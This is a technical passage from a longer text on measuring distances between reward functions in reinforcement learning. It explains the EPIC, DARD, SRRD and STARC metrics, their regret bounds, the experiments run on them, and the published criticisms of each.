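However, the cap is usually far too high to be useful. In a three-by-three grid with five actions (four moves and staying put), K can be as large as 9² × 5 = 405. If every reward is 1 or −1, ‖R_A‖₂ is 1, and an agent that follows the worst policy instead of the best loses at most 2/(1 − γ). The theorem improves on that trivial limit only if D is below 2/(16 × 405), or about 0.0003. If each action leads to a single known square, leaving out impossible transitions leaves only 45 and raises the threshold to about 0.003, but the guarantee then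 covers only environments with those transitions. Even at K's minimum of 1, D would have to be below 0.125.

For continuous states and actions, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a term for how far probability would have to move to turn the coverage distribution into the distribution of transitions the policies produce. They also assume that rewards change smoothly, because otherwise two reward functions could differ greatly on the thin path that an optimal policy follows while their average difference over all transitions stayed at zero.

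Skalse and colleagues make two criticisms of the theory. The first is that some of the results fail when canonicalisation and correlation use different distributions, as EPIC's definition allows. The proof above also relies on averages in which the state and the next state are independent. They aren't independent in recorded behaviour, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the EPIC paper's experiments with such data. The second criticism is that the theorem compares the loss with the size of the reward instead of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret relative to that range.

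No distance can guarantee nonzero regret in every environment, because regret is always zero where the agent's actions have no effect. A large EPIC distance therefore shows that two reward functions differ, but not that the difference would cause any regret in the agent's environment.

### Hand-written reward functions, and two rejected baselines

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on reward functions whose relationships they already knew. Two of these, Path and Cliff, are the pair on the three-by-three grid that share an optimal policy unless the agent can slip. EPIC puts them 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 between their canonical rewards. Sparse and Dense look quite different on the grid, but their distance is 0 because Dense is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse.

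The researchers devised two baselines because no established distance existed. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between episode returns, which earlier researchers had plotted against each other. ERC needs no canonicalisation when all episodes start in the same state, because shaping then lowers every return by the same amount.

With random start states, ERC can take almost any value. Suppose there are four episodes, two from start state X and two from start state Y. Their returns are 1, 0, 1 and 0 under one reward function and 0, 1, 0 and 1 under the other, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. Shaping both reward functions with a potential of 10 at X changes the returns to −9, −10, 1, 0 and −10, −9, 0, 1. The correlation is now 0.98, mostly because of where the episodes started, and the distance falls to 0.10, although neither reward function's optimal policies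 have changed.

The other baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches the scaled and shaped versions of R_A for the one nearest to R_B and measures the distance between them. Only R_A varies, because if both reward functions could vary, scaling could shrink both towards zero and the result would always be zero. NPEC then divides the distance by the distance between R_B and the nearest reward function under which all policies are equally good.

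NPEC isn't symmetric because it treats its two arguments differently. Gleave and colleagues prove this with an undiscounted example in which the agent stays forever in one of two states, so shaping has no effect. One reward function gives 0 and 2 in the two states, and the other gives 1 and 1. Halving the first gives 0 and 1, which differs from the second by 0.5 on average, but every multiple of the second differs from the first by at least 1 on average. Both reward functions are at distance 1 from indifference, so normalizing doesn't change these values, and the NPEC distance is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

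NPEC is also hard to compute because, outside small examples, it requires training a neural network to search for the best potential. The search may stop short of the true minimum in both the numerator and the denominator, so their ratio can be too high or too low. In two simulated locomotion tasks, the estimates often exceeded 1, the largest value possible under the definition.

All three distances were tested on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward function gives a reward of 1 near the origin, and an equivalent one adds shaping. The estimated distance between them was less than 0.001 with EPIC, 0.56 with ERC, and 0.58 with NPEC. The quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds to run 25 comparisons, while NPEC took more than eight hours to run the same ones.

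ERC did better than EPIC in one respect. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, EPIC put every reward function for running about 0.71 from every reward function for backflipping, as though they were unrelated. ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewarded movement in the same direction. The researchers suggest that ERC may therefore be worth using, but not on its own.

### Learned reward functions in a maze

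The most important experiment tested whether the distance predicts how well an agent will do. In PointMaze, a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions in one version of the maze. One came from regression on the true rewards and one from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations, and they differed in whether the reward could depend on the action. They then trained nine policies on each reward function, both in the original maze and in a second maze where the wall had been moved and blocked the old route.

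They measured each EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, taken from the behaviour of a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two.

| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
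| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, which the team designed to defeat EPIC, the two reward functions close to the truth produced good policies in both mazes and the two distant ones produced bad policies in both. Each learned reward function's EPIC distance varied by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions, and the order of the distances never changed. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, were much less stable. The NPEC distance from the truth was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the comparison-based one under random behaviour, but only twice as large under expert behaviour. For ERC, the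 ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward function, and those policies did well in the original maze, with average returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Anyone who judged the two reward functions by those policies would have approved both. EPIC correctly flagged the reward functions, which seem to have been accurate only for the transitions those policies made. Policies trained on them from scratch failed.

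The evidence that EPIC distance predicts return is nevertheless thin. The four learned reward functions fall into two groups with a wide gap between them, so the table shows that EPIC can separate good rewards from hopeless ones but gives little evidence about finer differences. Within the good group, EPIC gets the order wrong in the new maze, where the reward learned from comparisons produced a better return than the one learned by regression despite being further from the true reward. It also produced a better return than the true reward did, another case where the true reward function was not the best one to train on.

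### Mirage, and the choice of coverage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. An agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward. But measured on random behaviour, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned reward function, because a random policy rarely gets around the wall. On expert behaviour it is indistinguishable from the true reward, because the expert has no reason to go near the spot.

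The mixture exposes Mirage, at a distance of 0.397, because the expert's moves carry the point around the wall and the random ones then lead it off the direct route. Gleave and colleagues conclude that coverage should include all plausible transitions without wasting probability on absurd ones. They also note that no method that treats the reward function as a black box can detect a fault in transitions it never examines. The rollout method has the same limitation, but it would have found the fault here because a policy trained on Mirage is rewarded for seeking out the mirage, an advantage that a coverage distribution fixed in advance lacks.

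The appendix reports tests of four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One draws states and next states independently at random, so the point appears to teleport. Another confines random behaviour to a tiny square that excludes the goal. The researchers say that one distribution changes EPIC's ranking of the four learned reward functions and that two change NPEC's. But in their published figures, a second distribution also changes EPIC's ranking, because the two AIRL rewards swap places when coverage comes from a policy that heads for the wrong corner. EPIC was therefore no more stable than NPEC on this test. None of the four distributions put Mirage further than 0.05 from the true reward.

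In their slides, Gleave and colleagues state as a rule that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. Teleporting coverage fits this rule, raising the distance of the regression reward from about 0.03 to 0.40. But narrow coverage can also underestimate similarity, since confinement to the tiny square raised the same distance to 0.71. This is probably because the true reward hardly varies within so small a space, and correlation magnifies small errors when there is little real variation.

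### Later results

Researchers still use EPIC to evaluate learned rewards, sometimes in a simplified form. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) tests predictions of how far an agent has progressed towards a goal, and replaces EPIC with the Pearson distance because the rewards depend only on the state. This is valid because the canonical form of a reward that depends only on the state reached is the reward minus its average, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the Pearson distance. But the benchmark computes a distance for each trajectory and then averages them, so each distance reflects only the states in one trajectory.

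*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to vision-language models, which process images and text and here serve as reward functions. Fine-tuning reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. Because EPIC ignores shaping, the paper takes this as evidence that the rewards themselves improved and that the better policies weren't just a result of shaping.

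A larger test, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), gave a less favourable result. It covered four methods in which language models write reward functions as code, train policies on them and revise the code in light of the results. The study measured the distance between each round's best reward function and the one supplied with the task, using ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four tasks from the Gym MuJoCo benchmark. Average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World and 0.3 to 0.45 on Gym MuJoCo, well below the 0.65 and 0.74 for random reward functions. But closeness did not predict the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on Gym MuJoCo. Revision did not bring the rewards closer either, as the distance over five rounds fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and rose in 10.

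This weakens the claim that EPIC predicts training success, at least among reward functions that are all moderately close to the reference. It doesn't contradict the regret theorem, which guarantees little at such distances. The choice of coverage may partly explain this. The transitions came from a policy that already performed the task well, and in the maze, expert behaviour of this kind made Mirage indistinguishable from the true reward.

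## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards on transitions that can occur

EPIC's averages include transitions that can never happen, and a learned reward function may give these meaningless values. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain no such move, but its reward still affects EPIC's canonical rewards for ordinary moves.

One test isolated the effect with a reward function that matches a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returns random noise on every impossible one. In a simulated navigation task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, close to the 0.71 for unrelated reward functions. The noise matters only if moves such as teleporting could become possible.

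### Averaging over neighbouring transitions

Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) for the case where the laws of motion are fixed. It keeps EPIC's two stages and its Pearson distance but takes next states from the transition function. For a transition from s to s′, let S′ be a state that a random action leads to from s, and S″ a state that a random action leads to from s′. Then

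C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

| Term | Transitions it uses | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | the one under comparison | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | possible moves from s′ | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | possible moves from s | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | jumps from S′ to S″, some of them impossible | γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)] |

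The entries in the last column add up to zero, so DARD, like EPIC, is unaffected by shaping. They cancel for any transition function, so DARD assigns zero distance to two reward functions that differ only by shaping, even if its model of the environment is badly wrong.

The last term still includes some transitions that cannot occur, though they are close to ones that can. Suppose an agent on a line of 100 squares can stay put or move one square left or right, and it moves from square 5 to square 6. Then S′ is square 4, 5 or 6, and S″ is square 5, 6 or 7, so the last term includes a jump from 4 to 7. EPIC's averages include jumps of up to 99 squares. Choosing S″ from the moves available at S′ would avoid the impossible jump, but the potentials in the second and fourth rows would then belong to different states and no longer cancel.

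DARD needs a transition function, known or learned, that will stay roughly the same when the system is in use. Wulfe and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many physical settings. An agent that has just revised its beliefs about how the world responds has two transition functions, old and new, and would have to choose between them.

### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, a robotic arm reaches for a target. They fitted one neural network to a shaped version of the true reward. They fitted another to the same rewards on shuffled data, which included the kinds of impossible transitions that EPIC uses. They learned a third reward function from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The distances below are from the true reward, on transitions produced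 by random actions. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Reward function | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | True return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | True return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward, shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
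| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the ordinary regression reward and the true reward was 0.690, although policies trained on the regression reward did better than policies trained on the true reward. The DARD distance was 0.028. Training the regression reward on shuffled data cut the EPIC distance to 0.014, which suggests that impossible transitions caused the large EPIC distance.

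In Reacher, EPIC ranked the comparison-based reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the comparison-based reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances, 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for comparisons, were too close to suggest that one reward function had worked and the other had failed.

The tests also suited DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the networks' inputs included squared distances between s and s′, which the team chose because they make the learned rewards unreliable on impossible transitions. In Reacher, the team added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time step so that neighbouring transitions would earn clearly different rewards. Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of randomly generated reward functions and found almost no advantage for DARD, whose correlation with regret was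 0.782, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Those reward functions were not learned from data, so they had no unreliable values for DARD to exclude.

Replacing the true transition function with a learned one usually made little difference, but it can hide differences between reward functions. On an expert's transitions in Reacher, the learned model overestimated how far the arm would move near the target, and the distance of the regression reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143. Wulfe and colleagues also describe a driving model learned from records with very few collisions. If the model never predicts a collision, DARD may treat two reward functions that differ only on collisions as equivalent, unless the coverage distribution includes collisions.

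They suggest using such distances to check a reward function that a company regularly retrains. Engineers would compare the new version with the old one on the old version's validation data, and inspect the disagreements before release if the distance was large. This amounts to measuring how far a value has moved. But the old data may lack the situations that prompted the retraining, and the two versions could differ greatly in those situations without increasing the distance.

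### When neighbouring transitions earn similar rewards

DARD compares each reward with the rewards of neighbouring transitions, so it works badly when those rewards are nearly equal. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal several metres away, and each step covers one centimetre. Once DARD has subtracted the neighbours' average, only differences of about a centimetre remain. A one-centimetre error in the learned reward is then as large as those differences, although it is tiny compared with the full reward.

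Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, the maze from the EPIC experiments. The DARD distance between a regression reward and the true reward was 0.195 under random behaviour and 0.480 under expert behaviour, while the EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each time step five times longer, the DARD distances fell by a factor of ten or more, to 0.016 and 0.048, although the length of a time step has nothing to do with the goal.

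EPIC did well here because the true reward depends only on the current state and action. The learned reward therefore hardly depended on the next state, so impossible next states had little effect on the distance EPIC measured.

### Rewards that no policy can collect

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's canonical reward is not a shaped version of the original. A shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has a separate part for each state, whereas DARD's last term depends on s and s′ together. The canonical reward may therefore rank policies differently from the original, and canonicalising it again may change it further. It is also unclear whether two reward functions with the same canonical reward must be equivalent. Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound, so a small DARD distance lacks even EPIC's weak guarantee.

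A three-state example shows that a large DARD distance can be meaningless too. The agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and both move it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, both give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, R₁ gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and R₂ does the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under both, so the two functions rank policies identically.

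Suppose γ = 0.9 and all actions are equally likely. The impossible transition from 1 to 3 by a₁ has a reward of 1 under R₁. The second and third terms of the DARD formula use possible transitions, so they are 0. The last term uses the transition from 2 to 1, which is impossible and has an average reward of 0.5. The canonical reward is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

| Transitions | Canonical reward from R₁ | Canonical reward from R₂ |
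|---|---|---|
| 6 possible ones | 0 | 0 |
| 6 impossible ones by a₁ | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 6 impossible ones by a₂ | −0.45 | 0.55 |

If the coverage distribution makes all 18 transitions equally likely, the correlation is −0.993 and the distance is 0.998, almost the maximum. If it covers only possible transitions, as recorded data would, both canonical rewards are always zero and the distance is undefined.

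Using only recorded data doesn't solve the problem in general. On the line of 100 squares, the canonical reward for the ordinary move from 5 to 6 includes the reward for jumping from 4 to 7. Two reward functions that disagree only about such jumps can therefore have a nonzero distance even when compared only on real transitions. Wulfe and colleagues give this as the reason why, in Reacher, the ordinary regression reward had a larger DARD distance from the true reward than the one trained on shuffled data.

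### Working from recorded rewards

The formulas for EPIC and DARD need a reward for every transition they include, but sometimes the only data available is a list of observed transitions with their rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* deals with lists that cover only a minority of the transitions between their states, a condition called transition sparsity. It can result from too little data or from limits on how the agent can move. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions, however long anyone observes it.

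The usual way to estimate EPIC from samples is to add up the known rewards and divide by the number of transitions that full coverage would include, which treats every missing reward as zero. The paper shows the resulting error in an example with eight states, a reward of 1 for every transition, and random shaping with potentials of up to 20. The canonical reward should be zero, and it was when every transition was recorded. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

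The paper's alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), replaces DARD's doubtful last term with an average over the whole sample, then adds four terms to cancel the remaining shaping. Let S₁ be the states that follow s′, S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all the start states in the sample, S₄ those that follow S₃, S₅ those that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. The canonical reward is the sum of the terms in the first column. Each term is an average, and Φ(Sᵢ) is the average potential of the states in Sᵢ.

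| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S₁) | γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S₂) |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₂) − γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅) |

The first six terms use only transitions that can occur. The last two pair states that may never follow one another, but the sample is likely to contain some of the required transitions. For example, every state in S₁ is also in S₄, so recorded transitions from S₁ to S₅ contribute to the last average.

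SRRD also largely avoids the objection that DARD's canonical reward is not a shaped version of the original. Each correction depends on s alone, on s′ alone or on neither. If the start states and next states in the data have the same distribution, the corrections together amount to potential shaping. Under that assumption, the paper proves EPIC's regret bound with 32 in place of 16, because the canonical reward has eight terms instead of four. The bound is just as loose in practice. Even in the best case (K = 1, with every reward 1 or −1), it is useful only if the distance is below 0.0625.

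A second theorem concerns the shaping that remains when data are missing. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. If the only missing transitions are between states that don't naturally follow one another, the relative error the paper defines is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds support SRRD less than they seem to, because the leftover shaping has the same worst-case limit, 2M, for all three methods. The bounds differ only because the paper divides this limit by Z times the number of terms that remain, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC. A formula with more terms gets a better bound even if it removes no more shaping. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may not predict which method performs best, so the case for SRRD depends on experiments.

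### How well SRRD works

The first experiment, on a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, compared samples from a reward function with samples from a shaped version of the same function, so the correct distance was zero. As the number of recorded trajectories rose from 1 to 2,000, SRRD approached zero at lower coverage than DARD or EPIC did. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, coverage stayed below 10 per cent, and EPIC did barely better than a correlation of the raw rewards.

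The estimation method caused part of the problem. Dividing by the number of recorded transitions generally improved results for all three distances, though SRRD still performed best, especially at coverage of 20 per cent or less. Filling in missing rewards with regression predictions generally helped when the reward was a simple function of position, but tended to worsen results when the reward was irregular.

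SRRD can be inaccurate even when it does better than EPIC and DARD. In another test, the researchers inferred a reward function for an agent that tends to move diagonally across a 15-by-15 grid, then compared two shaped samples of it. The correct distance was again zero, but SRRD gave about 0.58 even when the samples contained every move the agent could make. With partial samples, SRRD gave 0.56 to 0.64, depending on how the data were gathered, while EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. An agent that rejected any revision with a distance above 0.5 would therefore have rejected an equivalent version of its own goal.

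The last experiment tested whether reward functions can identify the agents they came from. It covered seven settings, including drone battles, the video games StarCraft II and *Montezuma's Revenge*, robotic manipulation and hospital records. The researchers took batches of behaviour from different agents and gave each batch a reward function, either hand-written or inferred by one of three methods. They then attributed each unlabelled reward function to an agent based on the nearest labelled ones.

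SRRD was the most accurate distance in 23 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type. Its average accuracy was 73.6 per cent, against 70.0 for DARD, 69.9 for EPIC and 67.3 for raw rewards. Removing shaping therefore helps, but raw rewards alone achieve most of this accuracy. The task also requires only that reward functions from the same agent lie closer together than those from different agents, so a distance measure can succeed even if all its values are far too large.

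### The cost of an estimate

DARD and SRRD take more computation than EPIC. EPIC's overall average is the same for every transition, so a program computes it only once. DARD's last term varies with s and s′, so the program has to average over pairs of actions for each transition. Wulfe and colleagues used 64 actions in Bouncing Balls, which gives 4,096 pairs per transition and about 410 million for their 100,000 transitions.

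The SRRD paper objects to STARC metrics because of the computation they require, and compares SRRD only with EPIC, DARD and raw rewards. The STARC versions that performed best in tests require a value function, which gives the expected return from each state under some policy. Estimating one takes many rounds of calculation, and in large environments it requires training a neural network. The paper argues that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

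The objection is only partly fair. Skalse and colleagues point out that any fixed policy will do, such as choosing actions at random, so nobody has to search for a good one. But their estimates in a large environment were not accurate either. In Reacher, they estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. They attribute this to sampling noise, which increases the total whichever direction the errors take. The estimates still ranked the other reward functions sensibly, with 1.26 for one that added a second target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite.

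### Reward models for language models

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC for evaluating reward models when data with true rewards are available, but gives no example involving a language model. The SRRD paper leaves language models to future work and suggests separate distances for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning.

A reward model for a language model usually scores a complete answer to a prompt, and the formulas are easy to apply in this simple case. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode ends after the answer. Shaping can then only add the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. DARD's canonical reward becomes the answer's score minus the average score for that prompt, and the calculation includes no impossible transitions. The choice of answers still matters, because the distance between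 two reward models may be small on the answers a language model gives now and large on those it would give after further training.

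## STARC: distances tied to worst-case regret

EPIC and DARD are both built around a formula that cancels potential shaping, a way of rewriting a reward function that should not matter. EPIC's link to regret is a loose bound derived afterwards, and DARD has no regret bound. In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) called both designs ad hoc and objected that they handle only some of the relevant rewritings. They defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. The STARC metrics, which Skalse and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, grew out of this work but exclude EPIC. Up to constant factors, the STARC distance between two reward functions is the largest share of value an agent can lose by using one in place of the other.

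### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC metric starts with a canonicalisation function c, which maps each reward function R to a standard representative c(R). The function c must be linear, and R and c(R) may differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Two reward functions must also have the same representative if and only if they differ only by these two transformations. EPIC's formula fails the last condition because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues think they could drop the linearity requirement with some effort.

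The next step divides the representative by its size, which makes the unit of reward irrelevant. Any norm n will do as the measure of size. A norm is a length that is zero only for the zero vector, doubles when the vector doubles, and obeys the triangle inequality. If c(R) is zero, it stays at zero. Finally, a metric m measures how far apart the results are:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

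The metric m can be the distance given by any norm, or any metric within constant factors of such a distance, such as the angle between the two vectors. Shaping, redistribution and scaling are the only changes to a reward function that preserve how it orders policies in a given environment, so d is zero if and only if two reward functions order policies identically there.

Skalse and colleagues give two ways to canonicalise. Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) uses the value function V^π(s), the expected return from state s under a policy π:

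c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)], with S′ drawn from τ(s, a)

π can be any policy, as long as it is the same for every reward function. The formula gives the advantage of taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward but lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s), so the changes cancel. Redistribution has no effect because the formula uses only the average reward of each action.

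Suppose the agent can either try for A, ending up in C one time in four, or take B for a reward of 0. One reward function gives 4 for reaching A and −1 for ending up in C, and another gives 3 and 2. Trying for A is worth 2.75 on average under both. If π tries for A half the time and takes B otherwise, the start state is worth 1.375 under both. VAL therefore gives 1.375 for trying and −1.375 for B under both reward functions, so the distance between them is zero.

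An appendix to the STARC paper states that V^π could come from a different environment, chosen to make it easy to calculate. That works for shaping but not for redistribution. If the value function comes from an environment where the attempt slips half the time, the start state is worth 0.75 under rewards of 4 and −1, and 1.25 under rewards of 3 and 2. The canonical rewards for trying and for B are then (2, −0.75) and (1.5, −1.25). After normalisation these are 0.33 apart, although the two reward functions are equivalent in the environment of interest. An agent that has revised its transition function shouldn't reuse a value function calculated with the old one.

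The other canonicalisation picks the shortest representative. Any reward function splits into a part inside the subspace of reward functions that give every policy the same return and a part at right angles to that subspace. Keeping only the second part gives the minimal canonicalisation for the L2 norm. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding back any nonzero vector from the subspace would make the result longer, so the shortest representative is unique. Under the L∞ norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, several representatives can tie. Minimal canonicalisations give tighter regret bounds and simpler proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that this one needed too much computation to include in their experiments.

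### The three outcomes, worked through

In the example with certain outcomes A, B and C, the L2 projection subtracts the average from each value. The average of (4, 0, −1) is 1, so the projection gives (3, −1, −2). VAL gives the same result if π picks each outcome a third of the time. The swapped version (4, −1, 0) also has an average of 1 and becomes (3, −2, −1).

Both vectors have length √(9 + 1 + 4) = √14, or 3.742. Dividing by that length gives (0.802, −0.267, −0.535) and (0.802, −0.535, −0.267). They agree on A and differ by 0.267 on each of B and C, so the distance is

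√(0² + 0.267² + 0.267²) = 0.378

on a scale from 0 to 2. Skalse and Abate use half the L2 distance as their standard STARC metric, so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives 0.189 here.

For the matching regret, let (4, 0, −1) be the old value and (4, −1, 0) the new one. The worst-case regret is the largest drop in return under the old value when an agent switches to a policy with at least as high a return under the new value. Suppose the agent starts with a policy that reaches A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Under the new value, this policy returns 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 = 0, the same as always reaching C, so an agent guided by the new value could switch to C. Under the old value, the switch lowers the return from 0.8 to −1. The loss is 1.8 out of a range of 5, or 0.36, and no other such switch loses more.

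The same calculation for other replacements of (4, 0, −1) gives:

| New reward function | After centring | STARC distance | Worst-case regret, as a share of the old range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (104, 100, 99) | (3, −1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −1, 0) | (3, −2, −1) | 0.378 | 0.36 |
| (4, 3, −1) | (2, 1, −3) | 0.655 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 4, −1) | (−1, 3, −2) | 1.512 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 0, 1) | (−3, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

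Distance and regret rise together while both are small, but not always at larger values. Total indifference is closer to the old value than (0, 4, −1) is, yet it can lead to slightly more regret, because an indifferent agent might choose the worst option available, while (0, 4, −1) still ranks C last.

Other choices of c, n and m change the distance. With VAL and a policy that always takes B, the representatives are (4, 0, −1) and (5, 0, 1), and the distance for the swap rises from 0.378 to 0.439. If the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) replaces L2 throughout, the centred vectors are 0.333 apart.

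### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a pseudometric d *sound* if there is a positive constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The maximum and minimum are over all policies. The left side is the regret, measured by R₁, of moving from π₁ to a policy that scores at least as high under R₂. Neither policy has to be optimal, so the bound also covers an agent that has only partly optimised its reward function.

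A pseudometric is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires d(R₁, R₂) = 0 whenever each reward function gives all policies the same expected return. Without this condition, the distance between two such functions could take any value, since both sides of the inequality would be zero.

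Neither property is very useful alone. A distance of 0 between reward functions with the same policy ordering and 1 between all others is sound with U = 1, because regret can't exceed the whole range. But it isn't complete, because it gives even a trivial reordering a distance of 1. A distance of 0 between all reward functions is complete but not sound.

Every STARC metric is sound and complete, with constants that depend on the environment and on the choice of c, n and m. For the three outcomes with centring and the L2 norm, the best possible constants are L = 0.5 and U = 2/√3, or about 1.155. A distance of 0.378 between two values therefore implies a worst-case regret between 0.19 and 0.44 of the range, and the actual figure in this case is 0.36.

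A further theorem states that any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. The proof is short. Let d₁ and d₂ be two such pseudometrics, with constants L₁, U₁, L₂ and U₂, and let W be the worst-case regret as a share of the range. Completeness of d₁ gives L₁d₁ ≤ W, and soundness of d₂ gives W ≤ U₂d₂. Together they give

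d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂

and exchanging the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. If R₁ is indifferent, W has no meaning, but the argument works with R₁ and R₂ exchanged, because distances are symmetric. If both are indifferent, the extra clause sets both distances to zero.

So under this account of regret, any distance that bounds it from both sides is within constant factors of a STARC metric. Skalse and colleagues call this result "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. The answer is complete only up to those factors, so two equivalent distances can disagree about which of two revisions is smaller.

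### Why regret follows the angle

The proofs use occupancy measures, which turn the set of policies into a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and expected return into a linear function on it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the polytope's corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Finding the best policy means going as far as possible in one direction within the polytope, so at least one corner is always optimal.

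For the three outcomes, the polytope is a triangle with corners at A, B and C. A reward function gives equal returns along parallel lines across the triangle, and its centred reward vector is perpendicular to them. Equivalent reward functions have the same lines, and their returns increase in the same direction. If the vectors differ by an angle θ, an agent can move along a line where the new return stays constant while the old return falls.

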